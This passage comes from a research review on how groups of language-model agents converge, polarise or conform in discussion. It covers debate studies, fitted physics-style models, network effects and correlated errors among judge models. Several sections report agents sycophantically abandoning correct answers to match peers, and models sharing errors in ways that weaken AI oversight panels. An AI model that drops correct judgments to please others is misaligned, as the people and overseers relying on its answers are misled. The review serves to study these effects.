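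Two agents can move closer together without persuading each other. If a model, left to itself, rates a draft's clarity 7 out of 10, agents using that model that are told to start at 3 and 9 could both drift towards 7 even if neither responded to the other. This would look like averaging to an observer who tracked only the gap between their ratings.

### How often agents abandon their position under pressure

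When a question has a known answer, researchers can count how often agents talk each other into a mistake. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, groups of three agents built from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B debated general knowledge, common sense and school mathematics. Agents switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one more often than the reverse. The fewer of the other agents shared a correct answer, the more likely an agent was to drop it. Agents that resisted in the first round gave way more easily in the second. Telling the models that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them.

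This alone does not prove that the agents preferred agreement to truth, because a group that starts out mostly right has more correct answers to lose. If 75 of 100 answers are correct and agents change a tenth of all answers, whether or not they are correct, about 7 or 8 correct answers turn wrong and at most 2 or 3 wrong ones turn right. The link with peer support is stronger evidence of social influence, although an agent might reasonably doubt an answer that no other agent gave.

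*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* studied debates in which the agents disagreed at the start and at least one was right. On common-sense questions, two copies of Llama-3.3-70B failed to reach a shared correct answer in 86% of these debates. The paper calls this disagreement collapse, but the figure includes debates that ended in disagreement, so it overstates how often the correct agent gave in. Adding a third agent reduced the failure rate to 49%.

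The same paper reports a correlation of 0.902 between how often agents abandoned correct answers and how sycophantic they were. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, scored sycophancy by judging whether an agent had changed its response to match the others without reasoning of its own. The two measures overlap because both rise when an agent changes its answer to match a mistaken peer. Personality instructions affected accuracy less than the correlation might suggest. For two copies of Qwen3-32B, accuracy ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9% across 45 combinations of a neutral setting and eight personas, from combative to conciliatory.

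According to *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), communication can worsen reasoning in three distinct ways, through conformity, fragility to added context and failures of the consensus mechanism. The importance of each varies by model. Yang's results are also a reason not to attribute every concession to a wish to please, because an impersonal number moved DeepSeek about as much as a neighbour's opinion did (gains of 0.50 and 0.47 respectively). The same was true of Claude (0.09 and 0.11).

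To isolate the effect of discussion, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, compared agents who heard others with agents who only answered the same questions again. Each group had ten agents, five with personas firmly in favour of subsidies for electric cars and five with personas firmly against. After each of 20 rounds, the agents rated six statements, half of them worded in the opposite direction so that an agent that agreed with everything would score as neutral. The table shows how many agents stayed on their assigned side and how far the average agent moved on a scale from −1 to 1.

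| Model | On assigned side, no discussion | On assigned side, with discussion | Average movement, no discussion | Average movement, with discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 97% | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 90% | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 60% | 0.26 | 0.51 |

Discussion clearly moved the agents in the last three rows, but even with Claude Opus 5, much of the change was toward the middle. Of its agents, 40% left their original side, but only 20% crossed to the other, so the remaining 20% presumably ended exactly at neutral. The agents without discussion also wrote no statements, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of hearing others.

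With milder personas, unlike with firmer ones, Claude Opus 5's agents converged about as much in the control without discussion as they did with discussion. How readily a model appears to yield therefore depends on both the model and how firmly its prompt commits it to a position.

### Agreeing with the other agent or with the statement

Convergence can also come from a preference for agreement itself, regardless of who the other agent is. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had 140 agents discuss the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. The puzzle has no accepted answer that could attract the agents. In each exchange, one agent tried to persuade another, who could accept, reject or ignore the argument and move by one point on a seven-point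 scale.

The groups came to agree with whichever statement the researchers put to them, whether that statement was that the ship is the same or that it is different. Simple deference to the other speaker would not explain this. In a group with opinions spread evenly over the scale, agents would hear as many arguments against the statement as for it, and deferring equally to both would favour neither side.

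The two models produced this result in different ways. Mistral-7B agents were more likely to accept an argument when the speaker agreed more strongly with the statement, and they rarely moved towards a speaker who disagreed with it. Llama-3-8B agents accepted most arguments from either side but slightly preferred those that matched their own view.

The study's preprint, from February 2025, names sycophancy as one of the agents' two main characteristics. The version published that August, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025), instead attributes convergence to a directional bias, in which agents more readily accept opinions that favour the statement under discussion. This fits the Mistral agents well. The Llama agents accept almost anything, which looks closer to what the debate studies call sycophancy, but they must also have some bias towards the statement,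 or the groups would not have agreed with both versions of it. Both models are small and old by current standards, and the corresponding bias was close to zero in the two most capable models that Brockers and colleagues tested.

Agents often made fallacious arguments, especially ones whose claims had little bearing on the conclusion, and these arguments also changed other agents' opinions.

The wording of a criterion therefore matters for a panel. If its members favour whatever statement they are judging, they could give a draft a high score for clarity when asked whether it is clear and a low one when asked whether it is unclear. Using both wordings, as Brockers and colleagues did, would expose the bias.

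### Yielding to disagreement and hardening after agreement

In the learning-agent model, factions become less likely when agents yield after a disagreement and more likely when they grow surer after an agreement. Most of the measurements concern yielding, and most of those find it. All five of Yang's frontier models moved towards a single neighbour's number. In the debate studies, agents gave up even correct answers, and discussion moved three of the five models with committed personas well away from their assigned positions. But with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, every committed agent stayed on its side, and three of Yang's models barely responded to a group's written arguments.

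Much less evidence exists on how agreement affects an agent, partly because most experiments record an agent's position but not its conviction. If an agent at 70 hears another 70 and stays there, its coupling gain looks the same whether or not it has become harder to move. The archive experiment by Caticha and colleagues is an exception because it counts how many contrary records are needed to reverse an answer.

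In 88 of the experiment's 550 measurements, a trusted analyst, with 16 or 20 correct answers out of 20, agreed with GPT-5.6 Luna's initial opinion. The researchers report only the overall success rate, which implies at most about 29 errors. Even if all of those errors fell among these 88 cases, the model became surer in at least 59. So agreement seems to strengthen the model's conviction.

The rule that fits these data differs from the one in the learning-agent model, where every agreement adds the same amount. In the formulas of Caticha and colleagues, when the sender is trusted and the opinion is weak, the step after an agreement is about 46% as large as the step after a disagreement (0.49 against 1.06). When the opinion is four times as firm, it is about 5% as large (0.054 against 1.16). Each further agreement adds less, so an agent that follows this rule should harden more slowly than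 the learning-agent model assumes. Both percentages are still above the 1% that Vicente and colleagues used in their main simulations, where factions formed when there were few issues.

Evidence from other models is mixed. In Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues' GPT-4.1 groups, supporters of subsidies moved from an average of 0.67 to 0.91, as they might if allies had reinforced one another. But the GPT-4.1 agents' opinions spread even further apart without discussion (a standard deviation of 0.85, against 0.75 with discussion), so repeated questioning could account for the change.

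Brockers and colleagues measured uncertainty more directly, by how widely a model spread its probability over the possible answers. In Llama-3.1-8B and one version of Mixtral, uncertainty tended to increase during the discussion, which is the opposite of hardening. They also found that the other agent's influence faded after a round or two, as it would if opinions had hardened, but this happened whether or not the agents agreed. Grok's agents stopped changing their opinions while most of their disagreement remained, which resembles trapped dynamics more than the growth of factions.

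In these measurements, many models yielded to disagreement, but only one clearly hardened its opinion after agreement, and that was after a single message. A direct test would give an agent one, five or twenty agreements from the same peers, then count how many disagreements it takes to reverse the agent's opinion. If the count rose steadily with the number of agreements, the agent would have the response that sustains factions in the learning-agent model. If the count levelled off after a few agreements, like-minded agents could talk for a long time and still remain open to disagreement.

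## What groups of language-model agents do on a single question

Most language models yield at least a little when others disagree with them, so groups of them should tend toward agreement. Most experiments on whole groups find this, but some groups stay divided and a few hardly move. Nearly all of these experiments deal with one question at a time.

### Groups with friendly and unfriendly neighbours

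El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, ran 9,600 groups for their main analysis. In each group, 32 agents running on the same small model exchanged messages for eight rounds. The researchers ran every combination of four models, 60 questions and ten networks four times.

Forty of the questions were competition mathematics problems with two possible answers. Each agent saw the worked solution to a different problem, so the agents differed in expertise. The other twenty questions were political statements to agree or disagree with, such as that stricter gun control would reduce violent crime. For these, each agent played a persona drawn from a real person's survey profile, which included age, region and political alignment.

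Each agent received messages only from its neighbours in the network, and in the random networks it had three or four neighbours on average. The prompt sorted these messages into two lists, one from sources the agent tends to agree with and one from sources it tends to disagree with. El and colleagues assigned these labels at random in most networks, so a liberal persona could be told that it tends to agree with a conservative neighbour. In two networks, both regular grids, every neighbour was labelled as a source the agent tends to agree with.

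In each round, an agent answered the question five times without reasoning first, and its opinion was the average of those answers on a scale from −1 to 1. It then wrote two sentences defending its more frequent answer. The instruction to argue for that answer was the same whether the agent had split three to two or answered the same way all five times. In the next round, the agent saw its neighbours' latest messages but not its own earlier answers.

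El and colleagues describe each group by two numbers:

net opinion = average of all xᵢ,  conviction = average of all xᵢ²

where xᵢ is agent i's opinion. Conviction in this sense is how consistently agents repeat their answers, which need not match how hard they are to persuade.

### How common the three regimes were

The two numbers define three regimes. In consensus, conviction is high and the net opinion is far from zero. In polarisation, conviction is high but the two sides nearly cancel out. In indifference, conviction is low.

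Across all rounds, each regime accounts for about a third of the cases only because the researchers chose cut-offs to produce equal shares. For each model and type of question, they labelled the third of cases with the lowest conviction as indifferent, then divided the rest equally between polarisation and consensus. The overall frequencies therefore don't measure how often language-model agents polarise.

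The cut-offs also differ so much that the same label can describe very different groups. A firm split of 23 to 9 counts as consensus for GPT-4o-mini on political statements, while a firm split of 31 to 1 counts as polarisation for Gemma-3n on mathematics. A group can even be labelled indifferent when its agents are close to certain. This happens with GPT-4o-mini on politics if three of the 32 agents each give one odd answer in five and all the others are unanimous.

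Indifference dominated the early rounds and then declined, while consensus became steadily more common. Conviction rose for all four models on both types of question. The starting point was low partly because El and colleagues kept the questions on which the agents' answers varied most. They explain that when a model gives the same answer every time, there is no variation for discussion to act on.

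In some settings with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, 11% to 12% of groups lost a clear initial majority or ended with the opposite one. On mathematics, groups moved from a wrong majority to a correct one more often than the reverse. On political statements, three of the four models drifted to the right. Repeated runs with the same agents, question and network often ended differently, so chance also mattered.

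### Why conviction grew and friendly neighbours counted for more

To explain these patterns, El and colleagues adapted the Ising model, which physicists use to describe how the atoms in a magnet line up. Their formula gives the probability that an agent's next answer is yes. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, it is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h)),  h = aF + bU + g

F is the number of friendly neighbours who argue for yes minus the number who argue for no, U is the same difference for unfriendly neighbours, and g is the agent's own leaning. The weights a and b are fitted to the observed changes of opinion.

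| Model | Friendly weight a, mathematics | Unfriendly weight b, mathematics | Friendly weight a, politics | Unfriendly weight b, politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.03 | 0.18 | 3.00 | −0.47 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.91 | 0.51 | 1.76 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.94 | 0.36 | 2.34 | 0.32 |

A GPT-4o-mini agent with no leaning of its own on a political statement answers yes 95% of the time if one friendly neighbour argues for yes, and 99.8% of the time if two do. If a single unfriendly neighbour argues for yes, the agent answers yes 38% of the time. A Llama agent in the same situation answers yes 58% of the time, so even a source that the prompt describes as one it tends to disagree with moves it slightly towards that source's view.

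This suggests why conviction grows. Before the discussion, an agent may waver between the two answers. It then reads definite arguments, because even wavering neighbours have to defend one side, and its own answers become more consistent. Conflicting messages from neighbours cancel out at first, but they become rarer as the neighbours come to agree.

El and colleagues checked this by adding noise to the fitted formula. With a lot of noise, the simulated group's net opinion fluctuated around zero, and with little noise it stayed fixed. For every model and type of question, the noise level that matched the real agents was below the threshold between these two behaviours. The formula therefore predicts that conviction builds up instead of fluctuating.

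However, agents in this experiment cannot harden as they do in the learning-agent model, because they keep no record of past agreement. If both friendly neighbours of the GPT-4o-mini agent changed sides, its probability of answering yes would fall from 99.8% to 0.2% in one round. So an agent can have very high conviction, as El and colleagues define it, and still be easy to persuade.

Friendly neighbours have more influence because any neighbour exerts some pull, and the label adds to it or subtracts from it. For GPT-4o-mini on politics, the basic pull is 0.61, a friendly label adds 2.39, and an unfriendly one subtracts 1.08. A plausible source of the basic pull is the argument itself, which an agent can find convincing whoever makes it, but the experiment does not establish this. On mathematics, friendly neighbours with the correct answer had somewhat more influence than those with the wrong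 one, as we would expect if the content mattered.

### How much of the polarisation came from the set-up

El and colleagues conclude that hostile ties are too weak to hold two camps apart, which favours consensus, but this depends on how the ties are arranged. Suppose a Llama agent has two friendly neighbours who agree with it about a political statement and two unfriendly ones who disagree. The formula gives h = 2 × 2.34 − 2 × 0.32 = 4.04, so the agent keeps its answer 98% of the time. If every agent in both camps were in this position, the camps could last a long time even though opponents attract each other slightly.

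Random labels make such an arrangement unlikely, because some friendly ties will cross any division that forms. The experiment may therefore understate how well camps would survive in a group where agents trust only their own side. It may also overstate polarisation elsewhere, because GPT-4o-mini agents moved away from political opponents described in the prompt as agents they tend to disagree with, and they might not have done so without that label.

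The personas may also divide a group. El and colleagues note that strong and opposite leanings can keep a group polarised even when social pressure favours consensus, but they did not test this. One of the baselines they compared with their formula used only the persona and the question, and for three of the four language models it predicted the next answer about as well as chance. This is indirect evidence that the leanings were weak, and it is crude because the baseline reduced each persona to three numbers and learned from only ten political statements.

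The published results do not separate these causes. Some of the groups had only friendly ties, but the counts of the three regimes combine those groups with the others. A direct test would run the same questions on the same networks without the labels, and then without the personas.

### How fast groups agree and where they end up

The groups that Yazici and colleagues studied had no hostile ties. Twenty agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed one of eight topics, such as Bitcoin, veganism or remote work, for 80 rounds. Each agent's prompt set its starting position as in favour, neutral or against. Another model later scored every message from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In 50 discussions of Bitcoin, the standard deviation of the scores fell exponentially from about 0.4 to about 0.1.

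Under DeGroot's rule, the most persistent disagreement shrinks by a constant factor |λ₂| in every round, so the time it takes to halve is

t = ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

The factor depends on the network and on how much weight agents give to their own opinions. It is 0.5 in the first section's example, where the gaps between ten agents halve every round. At 0.9, the gaps take between six and seven rounds to halve. The measured times closely followed this curve, and better-connected groups agreed sooner.

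But Yazici and colleagues had prompted the agents to behave roughly like this. In every round, they instructed each agent to give its own previous opinion a weight of, say, 80% or 60% and to divide the rest equally among its neighbours. When they removed the percentages, the final disagreement was about twice as large (a standard deviation of 0.165 instead of 0.083). It is unclear whether agents without such instructions would follow the curve.

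DeGroot's rule correctly predicted whether a group would finish in favour, neutral or against in 32% of cases, about the same as guessing (33%). To see what mattered instead, the researchers started 150 groups with a large majority on one side. Groups that began mostly against Bitcoin stayed against it, while those that began mostly in favour could still turn against it. On veganism, groups tended to shift the other way, in favour. If a panel of evaluators agrees after a long discussion, that agreement may therefore reflect the model's view of the criterion more than the scores its members started with.

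### When the shape of the network matters

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that better-connected groups agree sooner. In this study, groups of 12 agents discussed a factual claim for eight rounds, and each agent gave a probability that the claim was true. The agents ran on one of eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters, and their networks ranged from a ring to fully connected. On false claims, changing the network moved a group's final average by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. Groups running on Gemma-3-4B ended up giving false claims a probability of 0.79, compared with 0.14 for Llama-3.1-8B.

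Dhayalkar also measured how each model responds to a single message and used the results to simulate groups of 10,000 agents on 27 networks. Differences in how well connected the networks were explained none of the variation in the final average.

The two studies conflict less than this title suggests, because they measured different things. In DeGroot's model, connectivity determines how fast a group agrees, but not what it agrees on. Yazici and colleagues found that the network affected the speed, and Dhayalkar found that it did not affect the end point. Starting opinions often lost their influence, which is a more serious problem for the averaging rule. With the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, simulated groups that started at an average of 0.3 ended in the same place as groups that started at 0.7.

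Dhayalkar's design also limited how much the network could affect the results. Each agent heard from one neighbour per round, so extra links brought no extra messages. Opinions also seem to have been scattered at random over the network, so a randomly chosen neighbour would on average hold the population's average opinion, whatever the network's structure.

In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) gave 100 agents strong opinions for or against the statement that the Ship of Theseus remains the same ship, then varied who was linked to whom. The networks ranged from ones where links mostly joined opponents to ones where they joined agents who agreed. In each of 100 rounds, every agent heard an argument from a random neighbour. On a seven-point scale, it moved one point towards the neighbour if it accepted the argument and one point away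 if it rejected it.

When the camps were equal in size and in frequent contact, agents using Llama 3.2 3B moved to mild or moderate agreement with the statement within about 20 rounds. When the links joined like-minded agents, the groups at both extremes shrank more slowly and several opinions remained at the end. The rules didn't let two agents with the same opinion change each other's opinions, so this drift presumably began with a few links between the camps.

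Agents running on Gemma 3 4B stayed divided 50 to 50 on every network. They might have ignored their opponents or rejected their arguments. The two responses would look the same, because an agent already at the end of the scale cannot move further away.

Gemma agents behaved differently when the prompt also included the distribution of opinions among their neighbours. Groups with a lot of contact between the camps now moved towards agreement with the statement, while groups with separate camps stayed divided. When only 10 of the 100 agents started in favour, the minority grew substantially only if most links joined agents with opposing views.

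In these experiments, the network mattered when it determined whether agents with opposing views met, and then only if the model responded to those views. Cau and colleagues' result resembles that of Martins, whose simulated camps survived when agents had fixed near neighbours but mostly disappeared when random links replaced local ones. To predict whether a panel will split, a designer therefore needs to know which agents hear dissent, and the number of links alone is not enough to tell.

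The results of El and colleagues fit this account. Their formula predicted individual answers with 75% to 86% accuracy on a measure where 50% is chance. A version that replaced each agent's neighbours with the group's average opinion was 54% to 74% accurate. So knowing who hears whom, and which of those ties are friendly, helps predict who will change sides.

El and colleagues also give an example in which the network appears to reverse the outcome, though they describe such cases as uncommon. On one question, a group stayed on its initial side in all four runs on a random network but switched sides in all four on a square grid. The grid also had only friendly ties, so its shape may not have been the cause.

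### Agents that never change their minds

Dhayalkar also fixed up to 10% of the simulated agents at a probability of 0.95. These agents barely moved the final average, but they made consensus much rarer. With Qwen2.5-3B, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7%, and polarisation did not increase. Dhayalkar concludes that stubborn agents fragment a group instead of persuading it.

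The definitions may account for much of this. A run counted as consensus if the standard deviation of all opinions was below 0.12. Suppose 10% of agents are stubborn and stay at 0.95, while all the others agree on 0.5. The standard deviation is then 0.135, so the run doesn't count as consensus even though 90% of the agents agree. It doesn't count as polarised either, because that required more than 20% of agents near each end. If the calculation included the stubborn agents, as the definitions suggest, reporting the spread among the others separately would help.

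### How personality changes the outcome

In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) varied the agents' personalities in 991 simulations, most with 100 agents and 30 rounds. Each agent's prompt described how open, conscientious, extraverted, agreeable and neurotic it was. The agents could post, reply and choose whom to follow on a simulated social media platform. Every five rounds, the researcher privately asked them for their opinions on a scale from −3 to 3.

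With Llama-3.1-8B, the main model, highly agreeable agents converged without becoming moderate. One representative run ended with 98 agents on one side of the gun control question and 2 on the other. The agreeable agents' average distance from neutral was about 1.5, compared with 1.3 for agents with average personalities. They also avoided arguments, sending only 4% of their replies to agents on the other side, compared with 17% in the baseline, even though many opponents remained.

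Highly neurotic agents instead formed two camps, with 51 and 49 agents in a representative run. Opinions in that run had a variance of 2.8, compared with 9 for two equal camps at the ends of the scale, so these camps were well short of the extremes.

Groups with more varied personalities had a wider spread of opinions but more contact between the sides. In groups of similar agents, the agents mostly agreed and rarely talked to those who disagreed. The varied groups would therefore look more polarised if judged only by the spread of opinions, but less polarised if judged by contact.

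Most effects of single traits did not carry over to other models. High neuroticism raised the variance of opinion by 0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it by 1.78 in Qwen2.5-7B. Across all ten trait settings, the effects had the same direction in different models about as often as expected by chance.

A more robust finding was that more openness spread opinions out among disagreeable agents but brought them together among agreeable ones. Bin Tareaf found this in three of the four models that passed a check on whether the personality prompts had worked. Qwen2.5-7B was again the exception. Whether a given set of personas divides or unites a panel could therefore depend on the model.

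### What one question cannot reveal

The table compares the designs.

| Study | Agents per group | Models | Rounds | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El and colleagues | 32 | GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3n-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | One mathematics problem or political statement | Conviction grew and consensus became more common |
| Yazici and colleagues | 20 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80 | One of eight debatable topics | Consensus, with an end point that depended mainly on the topic |
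| Dhayalkar, real agents | 12 | Eight open models, 0.5 to 9 billion parameters | 8 | One true, false or uncertain claim | End point depended on the model and hardly on the network |
| Dhayalkar, simulated agents | 10,000 | Rules fitted to the same eight models | 30 | One true, false or uncertain claim | As above; fixed agents made consensus rarer |
| Cau and colleagues | 100 | Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B | 100 | Ship of Theseus | Llama moved towards agreement when camps mixed; Gemma did so only when agents knew their neighbours' opinions |
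| Bin Tareaf | Mostly 100 | Llama-3.1-8B and five others | 30 | Two or six political topics, analysed separately | Convergence or two camps, depending on personality and model |

An experiment with one question cannot reveal factions that oppose each other across the whole agenda. Of the invented panels in the first section, the one with two camps and the one with unrelated views would both look polarised in a study of the accuracy criterion alone, because only the other criteria distinguish them.

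Bin Tareaf's simulations included several topics, but the analysis measures polarisation on each topic separately and averages the results. In the six-topic version, the personality mixes that divided agents on one topic usually divided them on the others, except immigration. Because this comparison is between mixes, it doesn't show whether the same agents stayed on the same side together across topics. Two groups could both split evenly on gun control and on a carbon tax, even if the two sides had the same members on both topics in one group and different members on each topic in the other.

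In the trust model of Caticha and colleagues, factions form because disagreement on one issue creates distrust that affects the next. Single-question designs also rule out this process. El and colleagues' agents could not learn distrust this way because their ties were fixed and they remembered nothing from earlier rounds.

The data that El and colleagues have released would still allow part of the test. The same 32 personas discussed all twenty political statements, one at a time, on the same networks, so one could compute each pair of agents' overlap across the statements before and after discussion. If the overlaps moved towards 1 and −1, fixed ties and personas would be enough to align opinions on separate questions, even when no conversation connects the questions.

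## How shared training shapes the outcome

Language-model agents usually start with much more similar opinions than the agents in most models from physics, whose initial opinions are random. Copies of one model share a prior, and so, to a lesser extent, do models from different developers. A group can therefore agree at the end of a discussion simply because it agreed at the start.

### Why separate samples can share an opinion

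Suppose a model answers yes 90% of the time when asked whether a draft is clear. Two copies that answer independently will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while agents that choose yes or no at random would agree half the time.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how similar the errors in separate answers are on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities few people know. Across questions, the errors of two copies of a model had a correlation of 0.906, because both were too high or too low on the same questions. For two different models, the correlation was 0.591. After the researchers subtracted the average error on each question, the errors of two copies had almost no correlation (between −0.01 and 0.03).

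A standard formula converts such a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent answers that n answers are worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

By this formula, 30 estimates from different models are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and 30 estimates from copies of the same model are worth 1.1.

### How much models from different developers share

Larger models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found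 that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

Forecasts show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

The most relevant measurements for an evaluation panel come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). Each judge chose the better of two responses, and the researchers compared these choices with reference labels. The table shows the results for 400 pairs.

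| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All six frontier models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Frontier and small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

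The three judges from different developers shared more of their errors than the three Gemini judges did. Adding weaker models made the panel more independent but less accurate on these pairs.

Some of the high correlation among frontier judges could come from faulty labels, since good judges will all appear wrong when the label is wrong. These judges disagree with only about 8% of the labels, so a few faulty labels could change the correlation a lot. Faulty labels affect how we should rate the judges' accuracy, but they don't make the judges' opinions any more independent.

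Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group is wrong together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 developers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems, about 2.5 times as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. In a debate on one of those 17 problems, no agent would start with the right answer.

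It is less certain whether models are equally alike on questions with no right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured how similar the responses were by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. Responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

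Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request will look similar even if they express different ideas. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8 for similarity. The responses in Jiang and colleagues' study passed this threshold two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. In a new test with 15 models, 80.5% of metaphors about time compared it to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied, so a panel's designer can probably reduce the similarity somewhat.

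### How conformity amplifies a small leaning

A shared leaning has a larger effect when agents also imitate one another. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, models this with a magnet formula much like the one El and colleagues used. Each agent answers yes (+1) or no (−1), and m is the group's average answer. In a large group where all agents see one another's answers, the next average is

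m(t+1) = tanh(β(J·m(t) + h))

J is the strength of conformity (which can include sycophancy), h is the shared leaning, and 1/β is the amount of noise in the agents' choices. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1.

Suppose βJ = 1.5 and βh = 0.1. An agent that saw no other answers would say yes 55% of the time. If the group starts evenly split, there is no majority to follow, so only the leaning has an effect in the first round, and the average rises to 0.10. In the second round, the agents respond to both this small majority and their own leaning, and the average rises to 0.24. It then rises to 0.44, 0.64 and 0.78, and settles at about 0.89, when about 95% of the agents say yes.

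With weaker conformity (βJ = 0.5), the average would settle at about 0.2, with 60% saying yes. Above the tipping point of βJ = 1, even a group with no leaning tends to move away from an even split, and chance decides which side wins.

### What happened in the investment and judging debates

Okawa tested these ideas on two realistic tasks. In the first, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents each proposed how to invest $10,000, then revised their portfolios over seven rounds after reading the others' proposals. Okawa measured bias as the share invested in the United States. In the second, six copies of GPT-3.5 judged 148 pairs of responses, each with one from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. Okawa measured how strongly the judges favoured GPT-3.5's responses.

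The main variable was the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. At temperatures below 0.5, both groups reached a biased consensus within a round or two. They also performed worse, with lower investment returns on one task and less agreement with human judges on the other. Higher temperatures weakened the bias. Giving the agents slightly different temperatures also weakened it and improved performance. The investment returns cover only about five weeks, so they are weak evidence of the portfolios' quality.

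These results do not prove that conformity caused the consensus. In the formula, a lower temperature increases β, which multiplies the leaning as well as the conformity. Suppose a model chooses between two one-word answers and picks the first 60% of the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, it would pick that answer 98% of the time. Ten copies would then be nearly unanimous before they exchanged any messages.

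One of Okawa's results lends some support to this possibility. In a task about gender stereotypes, agents assigned sets of jobs to a man's or a woman's name. When Okawa fitted the formula to these debates, the GPT models had negative conformity, meaning they tended to move away from the majority. Yet GPT-4.1 Nano still reached a strong consensus on this task at low temperatures. The leaning and the low noise may therefore have been enough to produce the consensus.

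### When a starting majority beats the leaning

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested conformity more directly in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They varied the size of the majority an agent saw and measured how often it chose each of two opinions. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, almost all the results followed a tanh curve like the one in Okawa's formula.

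The formula also implies that a group can settle on the side it would not normally choose. In the example above, the tipping point is an average of about −0.21, so if more than about 60% of a large group starts at no, the group will end up and stay at about 90% no, even though each agent leans slightly towards yes.

De Marzo and colleagues tested groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B. Groups that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" consistently moved towards self-identification. But when 90% of the agents started with biological sex classification, almost all groups stayed with it. Given a choice between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups always moved to renewable energy, whatever their starting majority.

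According to the fitted curves, a group could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma and about 30% with ChatGPT. Temporary pressure can also have a lasting effect. After 35 agents that always backed biological sex classification joined a group of 50 and later left, the group still favored it.

Small groups are more likely to start on the wrong side of the tipping point by chance. With the same numbers as before, each agent initially says yes with a probability of 55%. In a group of ten, there is about a 10% chance that three or fewer say yes, which puts the group past the tipping point. In a group of 100, the chance of starting past it is about one in a thousand. A larger panel of copies would therefore give more repeatable results, but mainly because it would reflect the model's leaning more reliably.

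### Biases that appear only in groups

Testing each agent alone may not reveal where a group will end up. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each interaction, two agents each chose a letter from a list of ten and scored points if they matched. Each agent remembered its last five interactions. Most groups agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds. Some letters won much more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference in their first choice.

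To find the cause, the researchers reduced the list to two letters and examined how agents responded to particular histories. After one history of matches and failures, agents chose M 85% of the time. When the researchers swapped M and Q throughout that history, agents chose Q only 45% of the time. This difference can't affect the first choice, because an agent has no history yet, but it later tips the group towards M.

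*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 11 pairs of words and four models. Interaction could strengthen an individual preference, create one or reverse it. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The word a group settled on also depended on the model. With "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences.

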